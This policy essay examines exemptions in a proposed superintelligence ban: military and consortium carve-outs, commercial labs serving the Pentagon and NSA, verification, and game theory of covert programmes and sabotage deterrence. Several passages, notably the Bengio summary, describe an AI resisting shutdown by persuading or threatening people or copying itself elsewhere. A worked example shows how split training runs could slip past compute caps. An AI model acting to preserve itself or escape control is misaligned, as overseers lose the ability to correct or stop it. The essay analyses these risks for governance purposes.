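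The EU's data-protection supervisor criticised the convention on different grounds in a statement before the final round of talks. The EDPS (2024) opposed limiting the convention to public authorities and regretted that it contained no "red lines", or outright prohibitions. It suggested the Council of Europe's protocol against human cloning as a model. The statement did not address national security.

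The governments' main reply is that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. That is a good reason for France rather than the EU to regulate French intelligence, but it does not explain why France could not limit its own agencies by statute or treaty. For military uses, public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" according to the AI Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. A treaty banning superintelligence would be part of that law, so EU governments could support a ban that covered their armies without contradicting the reason they gave for exempting those armies from the Act. They may not want to, since they also kept national security out of the Council of Europe's treaty.

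### Would an exemption void a ban?

The AI Act still covers a great deal despite its exemption for security services, because most hiring software and credit scoring has no connection to their work. The case against exempting states from a ban on superintelligence is that the ban would then have almost no effect. The argument has three premises: the harm comes from losing control of the system, loss of control does not depend on who builds it, and an exempt programme gives every rival a reason to start its own.

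In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains how people might lose control of AI. An AI that acts on its own will do better at almost any long-term goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, for instance by persuading or threatening them or by copying itself to other computers. If it is much more capable than people are, it may succeed. Bengio writes that no highly reliable technique exists for designing AI that is guaranteed to be safe. He also cites a survey of nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The concern is therefore mainstream, though many researchers think such outcomes are less likely than that.

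Besides loss of control, Bengio fears attacks by adversaries using AI, damage to democratic politics, and the power that a superintelligence would give to whoever controlled it. These harms need separate treatment in the argument because who builds the AI matters a great deal for all of them.

Loss of control, as Bengio describes it, would happen in the same way whoever built the system, even a navy. But its probability could depend on the builder, since one laboratory may test for longer, hire better people or stop sooner when something looks wrong. Bengio thinks that pressure from a military or commercial race would make developers careless, and that totalitarian regimes might miss their own mistakes. The argument against exempting states still holds if even the most careful builder would run an unacceptable risk. If some builder could make the risk very small, an exemption for that builder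 would be much easier to defend.

The claim about rivals is strong in one respect, since a treaty exemption is public and every military would know that its rivals might lawfully be building superintelligence. The exemption would also undermine verification, because an inspector who found a huge undeclared training run at an air base could not call it a violation.

However, the claim about rivals is hard to reconcile with the other two. A government that believed nobody could control a superintelligence would have no reason to build one just because a rival was building one, since a second uncontrolled system would not protect it from the first. Rivals would race if they thought control was likely enough to justify the risk. The argument is therefore most convincing if the danger is real and governments underestimate it.

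### Uncontrolled systems and controlled ones

The harm an exemption does depends on whether anyone can control the system. If nobody can, every exempt project adds to the risk for everyone, including the state that runs it. If, for illustration, each project had an independent 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 88% with twenty projects, 41% with five and 10% with one. A ban that exempted a single state would therefore be far better than no ban, and calling it "void" is too strong. But few people would accept a 10% chance of extinction as the result of a successful treaty. These figures are only a rough guide, because real projects would not be independent: they would copy each other's methods and mistakes.

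If an exempt state can control the superintelligence it builds, the project endangers other states and its own citizens rather than the state itself. Bengio warns that whoever controlled the first superintelligence might use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop others from getting one, and that a leader might use it for a "self-coup" against the country's own institutions. In that case, a single exempt state could be the worst arrangement, because nobody could balance its power. Two or three exempt rivals might deter each other, though they would also have reason to hurry. Reducing the number of exempt states to lower the risk of losing control therefore makes it more likely that one government dominates the rest.

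### What defenders of an exemption can reply

The most practical argument for an exemption is that governments may not agree to a ban without one. The history of the AI Act supports this, since the governments got their exemption and the rest of the Act became law. A ban that applied only to companies might also slow the commercial race and leave fewer projects to worry about. The Council of Europe's treaty is a less encouraging precedent, because exempting the security services was not enough to bring it into effect quickly. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May 2026. A later Council of Europe summary listed 21 signatories but no other ratification, and the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force.

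A state project might also be better guarded than a company's. Bengio suggests partnerships that would put most frontier work "under a secured governmental umbrella", with safe commercial products as a by-product. He thinks this would help against all the threats he lists, especially by securing the most advanced models. Guards and fences protect well against a foreign spy trying to steal a model, but they are less useful if the model itself misbehaves. Secrecy may even make that problem worse, because fewer outside experts can look for faults. Bengio also wants treaties, verification and laboratories under multilateral control, and he does not propose exempting a national project from international rules.

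The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best historical example for defenders of exempting states. It lets the five parties that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep their weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These states must not help others acquire nuclear weapons, and they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties give up nuclear weapons and accept international inspections of their nuclear material. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. In 2026 nine have it, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also limited the number, but the treaty very probably helped. It binds the armed forces of more than 180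 states, even though it exempts the five most powerful nuclear ones.

The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is reasonable for a superintelligence that its owner can control, because each additional owner would add to the danger and limiting their number would be worthwhile. It is much weaker for a superintelligence that nobody can control, which, unlike a warhead, could copy itself to another country's computers. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers had also already tested their weapons, and nobody could undo that. No state has a superintelligence, so an exemption would permit the creation of the first one. There is also no obvious equivalent of the treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear tests that could be used to choose the exempt states.

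The later conduct of the five exempt states supports the claim about rivals. The treaty limited how many states had the bomb, but it did not stop those five from racing each other. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from fewer than 40,000 when the treaty took effect in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet.

### The consortium that would be exempt

A ban could exempt an international body instead of national governments. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI). Member states would forbid work on advanced AI above a cap on computing power, except in the consortium's own highly secure laboratory, which they would support jointly.

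Miotti's draft treaty, published the same year, does not mention the consortium but might allow one. Article VI proposes an international agency that would research "highly powerful" AI and learn how to control it. The agency could lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely. The draft does not explain how the agency would get such evidence without building systems above the cap, and it does not expressly exempt the agency's own laboratory from the cap.

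A joint project is easier to justify than a national one. A state that belongs to the consortium has less reason to start its own programme, because it shares in the results and its scientists can see what the others are doing. If the system proved controllable, no single government would own it, although the members would have to agree on who gave it instructions. With no close rival, the consortium could also wait without being overtaken. States outside it would still have reason to worry, and a member could leave with what its scientists had learned.

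The main criticism of the exemption is that it causes problems wherever the cap is set. If the cap is low enough that exceeding it is certainly safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own important projects and will ask why only the consortium may do so. If the cap is so high that exceeding it might be dangerous, the same danger applies to the consortium, however good its security. The critics also argue that people can accept a line that nobody may cross, even to cure cancer or defend the country, but will not readily accept that others are more responsible than they are.

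A defender could answer that a sensible cap would be set well below the level at which systems become dangerous, leaving a margin in which the consortium could work carefully. But nobody knows how wide this margin is. Miotti's draft treats its thresholds as imperfect and provides for a review at least once a year, because better algorithms will make dangerous systems possible with less computing power. A safe margin might therefore disappear between one of the consortium's training runs and the next.

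## Commercial laboratories that work for armed forces and intelligence agencies

Any exemption for states, whether for one government or a consortium, assumes that someone can tell a state's AI project from a company's. This is hard with today's most capable models. American armed forces and intelligence services mostly use models that companies trained for the general market. The company supplies the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and sometimes engineers, and the agency supplies secret data, secure computers and the tasks. China's official policy is to combine civilian and military technology.

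### The Pentagon's contracts

On 14 July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). The department may spend less than the combined ceiling of $800 million, and even the full sum would cover only a small part of what these companies pay for chips and research. The department was buying access to models that investors and commercial customers had largely paid for.

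The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit Anthropic brought, records that defence and intelligence agencies have used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

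On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three memoranda intended to make the armed forces "AI-first". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists wider access to data and more computing power among the aims. Hegseth also ordered that every contract for AI services permit "any lawful use".

On 1 May the US Department of War announced agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The public knows little about the terms. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had told Congress almost nothing except that the contracts allow "lawful operational use". Warren (2026) asked for the full text of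 the contracts and why the department chose Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public.

### Anthropic's refusal

The dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law does not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

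Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

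Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in the statute Hegseth had relied on, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in that case covers risks from "any person" and does not require hostile intent.

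The Pentagon may therefore exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but the appeal ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to it.

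The Pentagon's argument was about who may set limits on the armed forces. Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, but he did not claim that the armed forces could ignore the law. If Congress prohibited government agencies from developing superintelligence, a contract for "any lawful use" would not permit that work, although the prohibition would have to be explicit. Warren points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, so "any lawful use" does not rule out their use.

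The appeal ruling could also weaken a safeguard that a ban might use, in which companies train their models to refuse to help anyone build superintelligence. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might design Claude to block work that the Pentagon considered authorised. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon could exclude a supplier whose model refused to do advanced AI research, unless the law had forbidden that research.

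### The security agencies and Claude Mythos

A Pentagon agency reportedly adopted Anthropic's most powerful model while the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude. Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would make the model, Claude Mythos, available to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, was soon using it, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, which relies on two unnamed sources who spoke to Axios. The sources also said that British intelligence services had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

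The reported work later went beyond defence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, which summarises a Financial Times article, describes about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working at the NSA to adapt the model and support its use. It is unclear whether they took part in live operations. Adapting a model may mean training it further, or only writing instructions for it and connecting it to the agency's software. A ban would have to treat these very differently, even though the same engineers could do both in the same office.

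The arrangement was insecure for both sides. In late June, the NSA reportedly lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after the administration imposed export restrictions. California Telegraph's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, the source for this, deserves some caution because it reprints a Russian state outlet's account of a New York Times report. In July, The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), also relying on unnamed sources, reported that the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in government code.

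If the reports are right, the NSA wanted a model from a company that its parent department had declared a security risk. The most likely reason is that it had no model as good of its own, though it may have had a comparable one and wanted a second.

### Planning for general AI

Congress has told the Pentagon to prepare for more capable systems than these. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must prepare policy for AI more advanced than any that existed when the Act passed, including artificial general intelligence. It must consider how to adopt and govern such systems and what rivals are developing, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

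The section creates a planning committee and does not order anyone to build general AI. Still, a department that has spent a year planning how to adopt such systems may find it harder to support a ban on more capable ones.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence. The original Manhattan Project built its own reactors and enrichment plants, though companies ran many of them. The Commission wanted the government to give multiyear contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so even this national programme would rely on commercial laboratories.

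### China's military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military research and industry. The armed forces are supposed to benefit from commercial technology, and companies are supposed to benefit from defence research and orders. Chinese governments had tried versions of this for decades before Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. In 2017 the Communist Party created a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, with Xi as chairman, to coordinate the party, the ministries and the armed forces. A separate state agency, SASTIND, supervises the defence industry. The industry gets research and engineers from seven universities with which it has long ties. Analysts call these universities the "Seven Sons of National Defence".

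Chinese law also lets officials obtain help without a contract. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. It is not publicly known how often officials invoke it against AI companies.

Procurement records are better evidence of what the army buys. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University examined 2,857 award notices for AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. They found that big state-owned defence groups were still leading suppliers, but nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won at least two contracts were firms that reported no state ownership. Many of these firms were young.

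DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind some of the best-known openly available models, appears often in such records. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that procurement documents from the army and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times. In October, Reuters reported finding about a dozen tenders from army bodies that year that named DeepSeek's models. Some of these tenders may not have led to purchases. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, an army unit can also download a model, or pay another firm to install it, without DeepSeek's involvement. A tender that names the model is therefore weak evidence that the company itself works for the army.

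Some scholars think that Western accounts exaggerate how well the policy works. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argue that American officials often mistake Beijing's ambitions for results. The policy, they write, partly imitates American practice and struggled with bureaucratic divisions and state-owned groups reluctant to share the market. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick found that Chinese defence experts were worried about the quality of the army's data, networks and testing. The later contract study suggests that more private firms have since entered the market, but winning two contracts does not make a firm part of the army. On the public record, leading AI companies are at least as closely connected to the security services in the United States as in China.

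### If the ban covers only companies

A rule that bound only companies would still stop most of today's frontier training. The NSA could not use a successor to Mythos if Anthropic were not allowed to train one. Other agencies would have the same problem, since the classified networks also use commercial models. This is an argument for starting with companies, particularly if governments refuse a broader rule.

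The effect might not last, because governments could hire the engineers the ban put out of work, and some already have or plan the hardware. In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help it build a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. The draft by Scher and colleagues would cap a training run at 10^24 operations. Even if each Blackwell chip were no faster than the older H100, the machine could perform that many in about three hours. The Department plans to use it for scientific research, but a later government could use it for something else.

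The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act suggests that a president might also get around a ban by ordering a company to train a forbidden system for national defence. The company would then have to decide which law to obey. The drafters of a ban could prevent this conflict by stating that no procurement order can authorise what the ban prohibits.

### If the ban exempts the state

An exemption for state programmes could let companies keep developing superintelligence as government contractors. If a ban copied the EU AI Act's exemption, which extends to private firms working for the security services, a company could ask an agency to adopt its largest project. The agency might readily agree, since it would get the model and a claim on the company's best engineers. Investors could pay for much of the training, as they do now, if they expected the ban to end one day.

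The eight companies with classified-network agreements include several of the world's leading AI developers, so if a ban exempted military and intelligence work, that work could continue in the same data centres with the same staff. An agency refused by one company could turn to another, so refusals would not restrain it for long. Anthropic objected to two uses of its model but not to supplying the armed forces, and Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had not raised such concerns.

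Drafters could limit the exemption to laboratories that the government owns. This would exclude a company's own data centre but not its employees. The US government owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and pays a contractor to run it. A company could run a government-owned AI laboratory in the same way. To exclude company employees, the exemption would also have to require government staff, and agencies would then have to compete with the companies' salaries.

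### What another government can see

Foreign analysts are unlikely to get the contracts if a US senator cannot, so they have to judge these arrangements from press releases, leaks and satellite pictures. An analysis on the website of Fudan University, in Shanghai, infers from the Pentagon's public statements that the American armed forces are moving generative AI into more sensitive work. The inference is reasonable, but it cannot establish whether a company is selling the Pentagon an existing model or training a new one for it.

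A company training its next commercial model in a large Texas data centre could use the same chips for classified work at night, and a foreign observer could not tell from the building. An American analyst looking at a data centre near Beijing has the same problem. China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it worse, because the Chinese government has said that it wants civilian technology to serve the army. American officials would therefore give little weight to a Chinese company's denial that it does military work, even if the scholars who doubt the policy's success are right about that company.

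Neither government could safely treat the other's commercial laboratories as civilian if a ban exempted states. If the ban covered everyone, inspectors would only need to know how much training a project involved and whether the rules allowed it, regardless of who owned it.

### A model with two owners

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10^24 FLOP. A company trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, declares the run and passes every inspection. It then gives a copy of the weights to a signals-intelligence agency, which loads them onto 1,000 H100 chips in a classified data centre. At half their peak speed, the chips perform about 10^18 operations a second. The agency spends six days training the model on records of computer break-ins, which adds about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

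Neither run exceeded the limit, but the model has now had 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training. That amount alone would not make it a superintelligence, since DeepSeek-V3 took about twice as much. However, the agency spent all of the extra training on one dangerous skill, so the model may have become much better at hacking than one would expect from the total. A laboratory and an agency could split training in the same way under a higher limit.

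If the ban covers only companies, nobody has broken it, because the company stayed below the limit and the ban does not apply to the agency. A state exemption would also let the company's own engineers run the second stage at the agency under contract. If the ban covers everyone but limits each training run separately, the agency could repeat its six days of training as often as it liked. To prevent this, the rule would have to add up all the training that a model had received, whoever did it.

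The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid the agency's run outright, because it caps further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP. The agency might try to avoid this by dividing the work into runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no permission. Its data centre takes just under three hours to reach 10^22 FLOP, so the agency could stop shortly before then, save the model and continue from it in a new run. About fifty such runs would equal the six days of training. An inspector would surely call this a single run, but only if the agency let the inspector see the records.

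The company probably could not report the second stage. In the Anthropic case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, and cannot alter the model or shut it down once the Pentagon has it. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the restrictions on use in its contract. Satellites would not help much either, because a thousand H100s draw less than a megawatt, or perhaps one and a half with cooling and other equipment, and the agency can use the same chips to run a model or to train it.

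A treaty could require every transfer of a model's weights to include a record of all the model's past training. Companies could then deliver large models only to sites where inspectors are allowed to check and update that record. The agency in the example would have to admit foreign inspectors to a building where it keeps its records of breaking into computers, perhaps including those of the inspectors' own government.

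## The fear that a rival is building in secret

Inspectors cannot see into every building, so a government that joins a ban must accept some chance that a rival is cheating. Opponents of a ban argue that no responsible government could take that risk. If a hidden programme produced a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they might gain power over every other country and keep it. A state that had honoured the ban could not then catch up, and proof that its rival had broken the treaty would not help it. Each government would therefore keep a secret programme going even after signing the ban, and would expect the others to do the same.

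*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) emphasizes this fear. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They think a state with sole control of superintelligence could hold a "strategic monopoly" on power, and that each side will keep going for fear that the other is working in secret. They also expect that leaders might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of the AI if the alternative were falling behind.

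The fear that a rival is building superintelligence in secret is a more serious objection to a ban than the usual one that states cheat on treaties. Under most arms treaties, a small violation brings a small advantage. If two countries may keep 1,000 missiles each and one hides another 50, its rival can still retaliate and has years to respond. A state that discovered a rival's superintelligence might not have the means or the time to respond.

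### When the dilemma is severe

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis argued that the fear of being cheated drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and respond to its rival instead of guessing what it will do. Jervis used the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb as an example. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". President Truman sided with the supporters in January 1950.

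The margin of time in AI appears to be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their draft also leaves existing chips running under supervision, so a state that expelled the inspectors could attempt a breakout, a rapid move from compliance to the forbidden capability. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues did not require dismantling because they wanted to preserve safe uses of AI.

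The dilemma also depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether observers can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Jervis thought the worst case was a world where attack has the advantage and the preparations look alike, because even a peaceful state then has to arm like an aggressor. He thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. Secret AI projects would also fit the description if the first superintelligence could disable its owner's rivals, since a data centre that trains an AI to protect military networks looks the same as one that trains an AI to attack them.

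Officials can also make the dilemma look worse than it is. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered the cases in which Britain built one, Russia did, or both did, and recommended that Britain build. It left out the case in which neither did. A defence ministry that compares winning an AI race only with losing it would make the same mistake.

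### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Two states, A and B, have joined a ban. For A, winning the race to superintelligence is worth 100, a win by B is worth −100, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000, whoever causes it. If neither state builds superintelligence, A gets 0. Building it ends in catastrophe with probability p, and B is cheating with probability q. If both build, each is equally likely to win and the probability of catastrophe is still p.

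A's average result is then:

- 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p if only A builds
- −1,000 × p if both build, since the chances of winning and losing cancel out
- −100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p if only B builds

| A's average result | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 45 | −10 | −120 |
| Both build | −50 | −100 | −200 |
| Only B builds | −145 | −190 | −280 |

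At p = 5%, A should build whether B is honest or cheating, so inspections that proved B's honesty would not change A's decision. If B is honest, A gets 45 by building and 0 by abstaining. If B is cheating, A loses 50 by building and 145 by abstaining.

At p = 10%, building loses A 10 if B is honest and gains it 90 (−100 instead of −190) if B is cheating. The average gain from building is 90q − 10(1 − q), or 100q − 10, which is positive only if q exceeds 10%. At p = 20%, building loses A 120 if B is honest and gains it 80 if B is cheating. The average gain is then 80q − 120(1 − q), or 200q − 120, which is positive only if q exceeds 60%.

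These cases match two games that Jervis uses. At 5%, the states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by cheating even though both would be better off if neither did. At 10% and 20%, they are in a Stag Hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit. A hunter leaves his post only because he fears that another will. Inspections could solve the problem in the Stag Hunt, because each state wants to abstain if it is confident that the other will.

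The example so far assumes that a second programme adds no danger, so if A were certain that B was cheating, it would build at any risk below 100%. The result changes if each programme carries an independent risk. At p = 20%, the chance that both avoid catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the total risk is 36%. A then loses 360 on average if both build and 280 if only B does. If B is honest, A loses 120 on average by building and nothing by abstaining. A should therefore abstain at any q.

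Real programmes would probably fall between these two assumptions. But at p = 20%, a second programme would only have to raise the total risk to 28% to remove A's reason for building, and competition might raise it further. Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety, in a collection from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*).

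### If leaders believed that nobody could control it

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the premise that anybody could win. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat and would help enforce a treaty to save itself. They point out that even North Korea, which defied international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them. In the worked example, their view corresponds to p close to 100%. At exactly 100%, A loses 1,000 by building if B is honest and gains nothing by building if B is cheating.

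Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state might cheat if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and they call such a state "reckless". But at those odds, even a careful state that valued the outcomes the same way would have reason to build. They think the evidence points to much worse odds. They also want monitoring and enforcement, by military force if necessary, in case some leaders disagree.

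A coalition of great powers, such as one that included the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, might well deter a single smaller state whose leaders did not see the danger. If the American or Chinese government doubted the danger, a threat of force against it would be much less credible, because both countries have nuclear weapons.

A moderate belief in the danger may not be enough either. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade leaders to stop. In the example, A would still build at that level of risk if it thought there was more than a 10% chance that its rival was cheating. The result depends on how bad leaders consider extinction. If A counted the loss from extinction as 10,000 instead of 1,000, it would build only if it thought the chance of cheating exceeded 91%. Scher and colleagues are therefore right if leaders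 consider extinction far worse than defeat, but officials whose job is to prevent defeat may not see it that way.

Scher and colleagues concede that their verification and enforcement might fail, and that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. In the example, a government in that position would have to decide whether to build without knowing p or q. It would probably hear the strongest warnings about q from its own intelligence services, which might also be asking for money to build.

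### If the prize is smaller

The objection also assumes that winning would bring lasting dominance. The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts this in an article for Perry World House (Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*). Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. Better decisions would not get an army through a well-prepared defence without heavy losses, and a superior cyber-weapon could not reliably get into a computer with no network connection. Faster weapons would prompt countermeasures, as drones have in Ukraine. Above all, a country with advanced AI would still be vulnerable to nuclear weapons, since one warhead that got through could do intolerable damage.

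Weisiger concludes that governments sharing his view will have less reason to race or keep their work secret. The example supports him. If winning is worth 20 and losing is worth −20, then at p = 5% building leaves A 31 worse off if B is honest and 19 better off if B is cheating. Building is the better choice only if q exceeds 62%, whereas with stakes of 100 it always was. A government that expects a modest prize can accept a ban even if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is fairly low.

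However, his argument is about artificial general intelligence, and superintelligence would be more capable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the main advantage would come from speed of invention rather than from any particular weapon. A state with superhuman scientists could produce new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might eventually defeat their nuclear forces. Weisiger's examples cannot rule this out, because no country in those wars could invent weapons that quickly. But a defence minister would take a great risk by staking the country's survival on an untested system that had to find every hostile submarine.

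### Sabotage as a deterrent

If states cannot trust one another's promises, they might rely on threats instead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state which sees a rival bidding for dominance through AI will sabotage the project. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would start with spying and could escalate to cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centres. In nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to stop the dangerous project before it finishes.

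The threat of sabotage would apply to a project regardless of who owns it, so it could restrain a military laboratory that a ban had exempted. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research, in which many AIs design their successors without people, as one clear trigger. They think states could negotiate others, and that fear of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections.

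In the worked example, the ability to sabotage makes abstaining less frightening. At p = 5%, a state that abstains while its rival cheats loses 145 on average. If it could disable four out of five such projects before they finished, it would lose only 29. But cheating against an honest rival would still be worth 9 on average if the project had a one-in-five chance of surviving, compared with 0 for abstaining. A ban would need a further penalty to remove this temptation, such as sanctions that lowered the cheat's payoff by at least 12 each time it was caught.

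Hendrycks and Khoja report a similar criticism from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state that stops its programme voluntarily loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try to build. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state determined to build would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. These effects would help against a large, visible project, but less against a secret one, whose owners would rely on concealment rather than physical protection.

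Other critics doubt that there would be time to act. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft with Scher and others, argued that autonomous research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, which also published the draft, points out that an earlier proposal to enforce a ban with airstrikes assumes outsiders can detect AI progress early enough for an attack to prevent superintelligence. Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and Oscar Delaney also questioned whether victims could tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja say this does not matter, because a project's owners would fear losing it whoever was responsible. But a state might retaliate against the wrong country.

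### How well rivals can see each other

Both a ban and a threat of sabotage require states to detect secret projects. Jason Ross Arnold considers this the main weakness of MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Analysts count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is harder to observe. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. If China bought chips for an ordinary cloud service, Washington could also become alarmed and attack unnecessarily. Knowing that the other might strike by mistake, each government would have a reason to strike first.

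Arnold thinks China can more easily find out what its rival is building, because American companies guard their secrets poorly and Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate. But Chinese companies publish many of their models. Either government might also spread false information to make its own programme look less advanced. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but argue that it would be a problem in any race, whether or not states threatened sabotage.

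A ban would make one part of the analysts' work easier. Without it, they have to judge from outside how close a data centre is to producing superintelligence. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they would only have to establish that a large cluster exists and that its owner has not declared it. But a ban would also remove a source of information. Companies now announce their best models, and other governments learn from them roughly what is possible. If those announcements stopped, the remaining advanced work would be done by organisations that don't publicise it.

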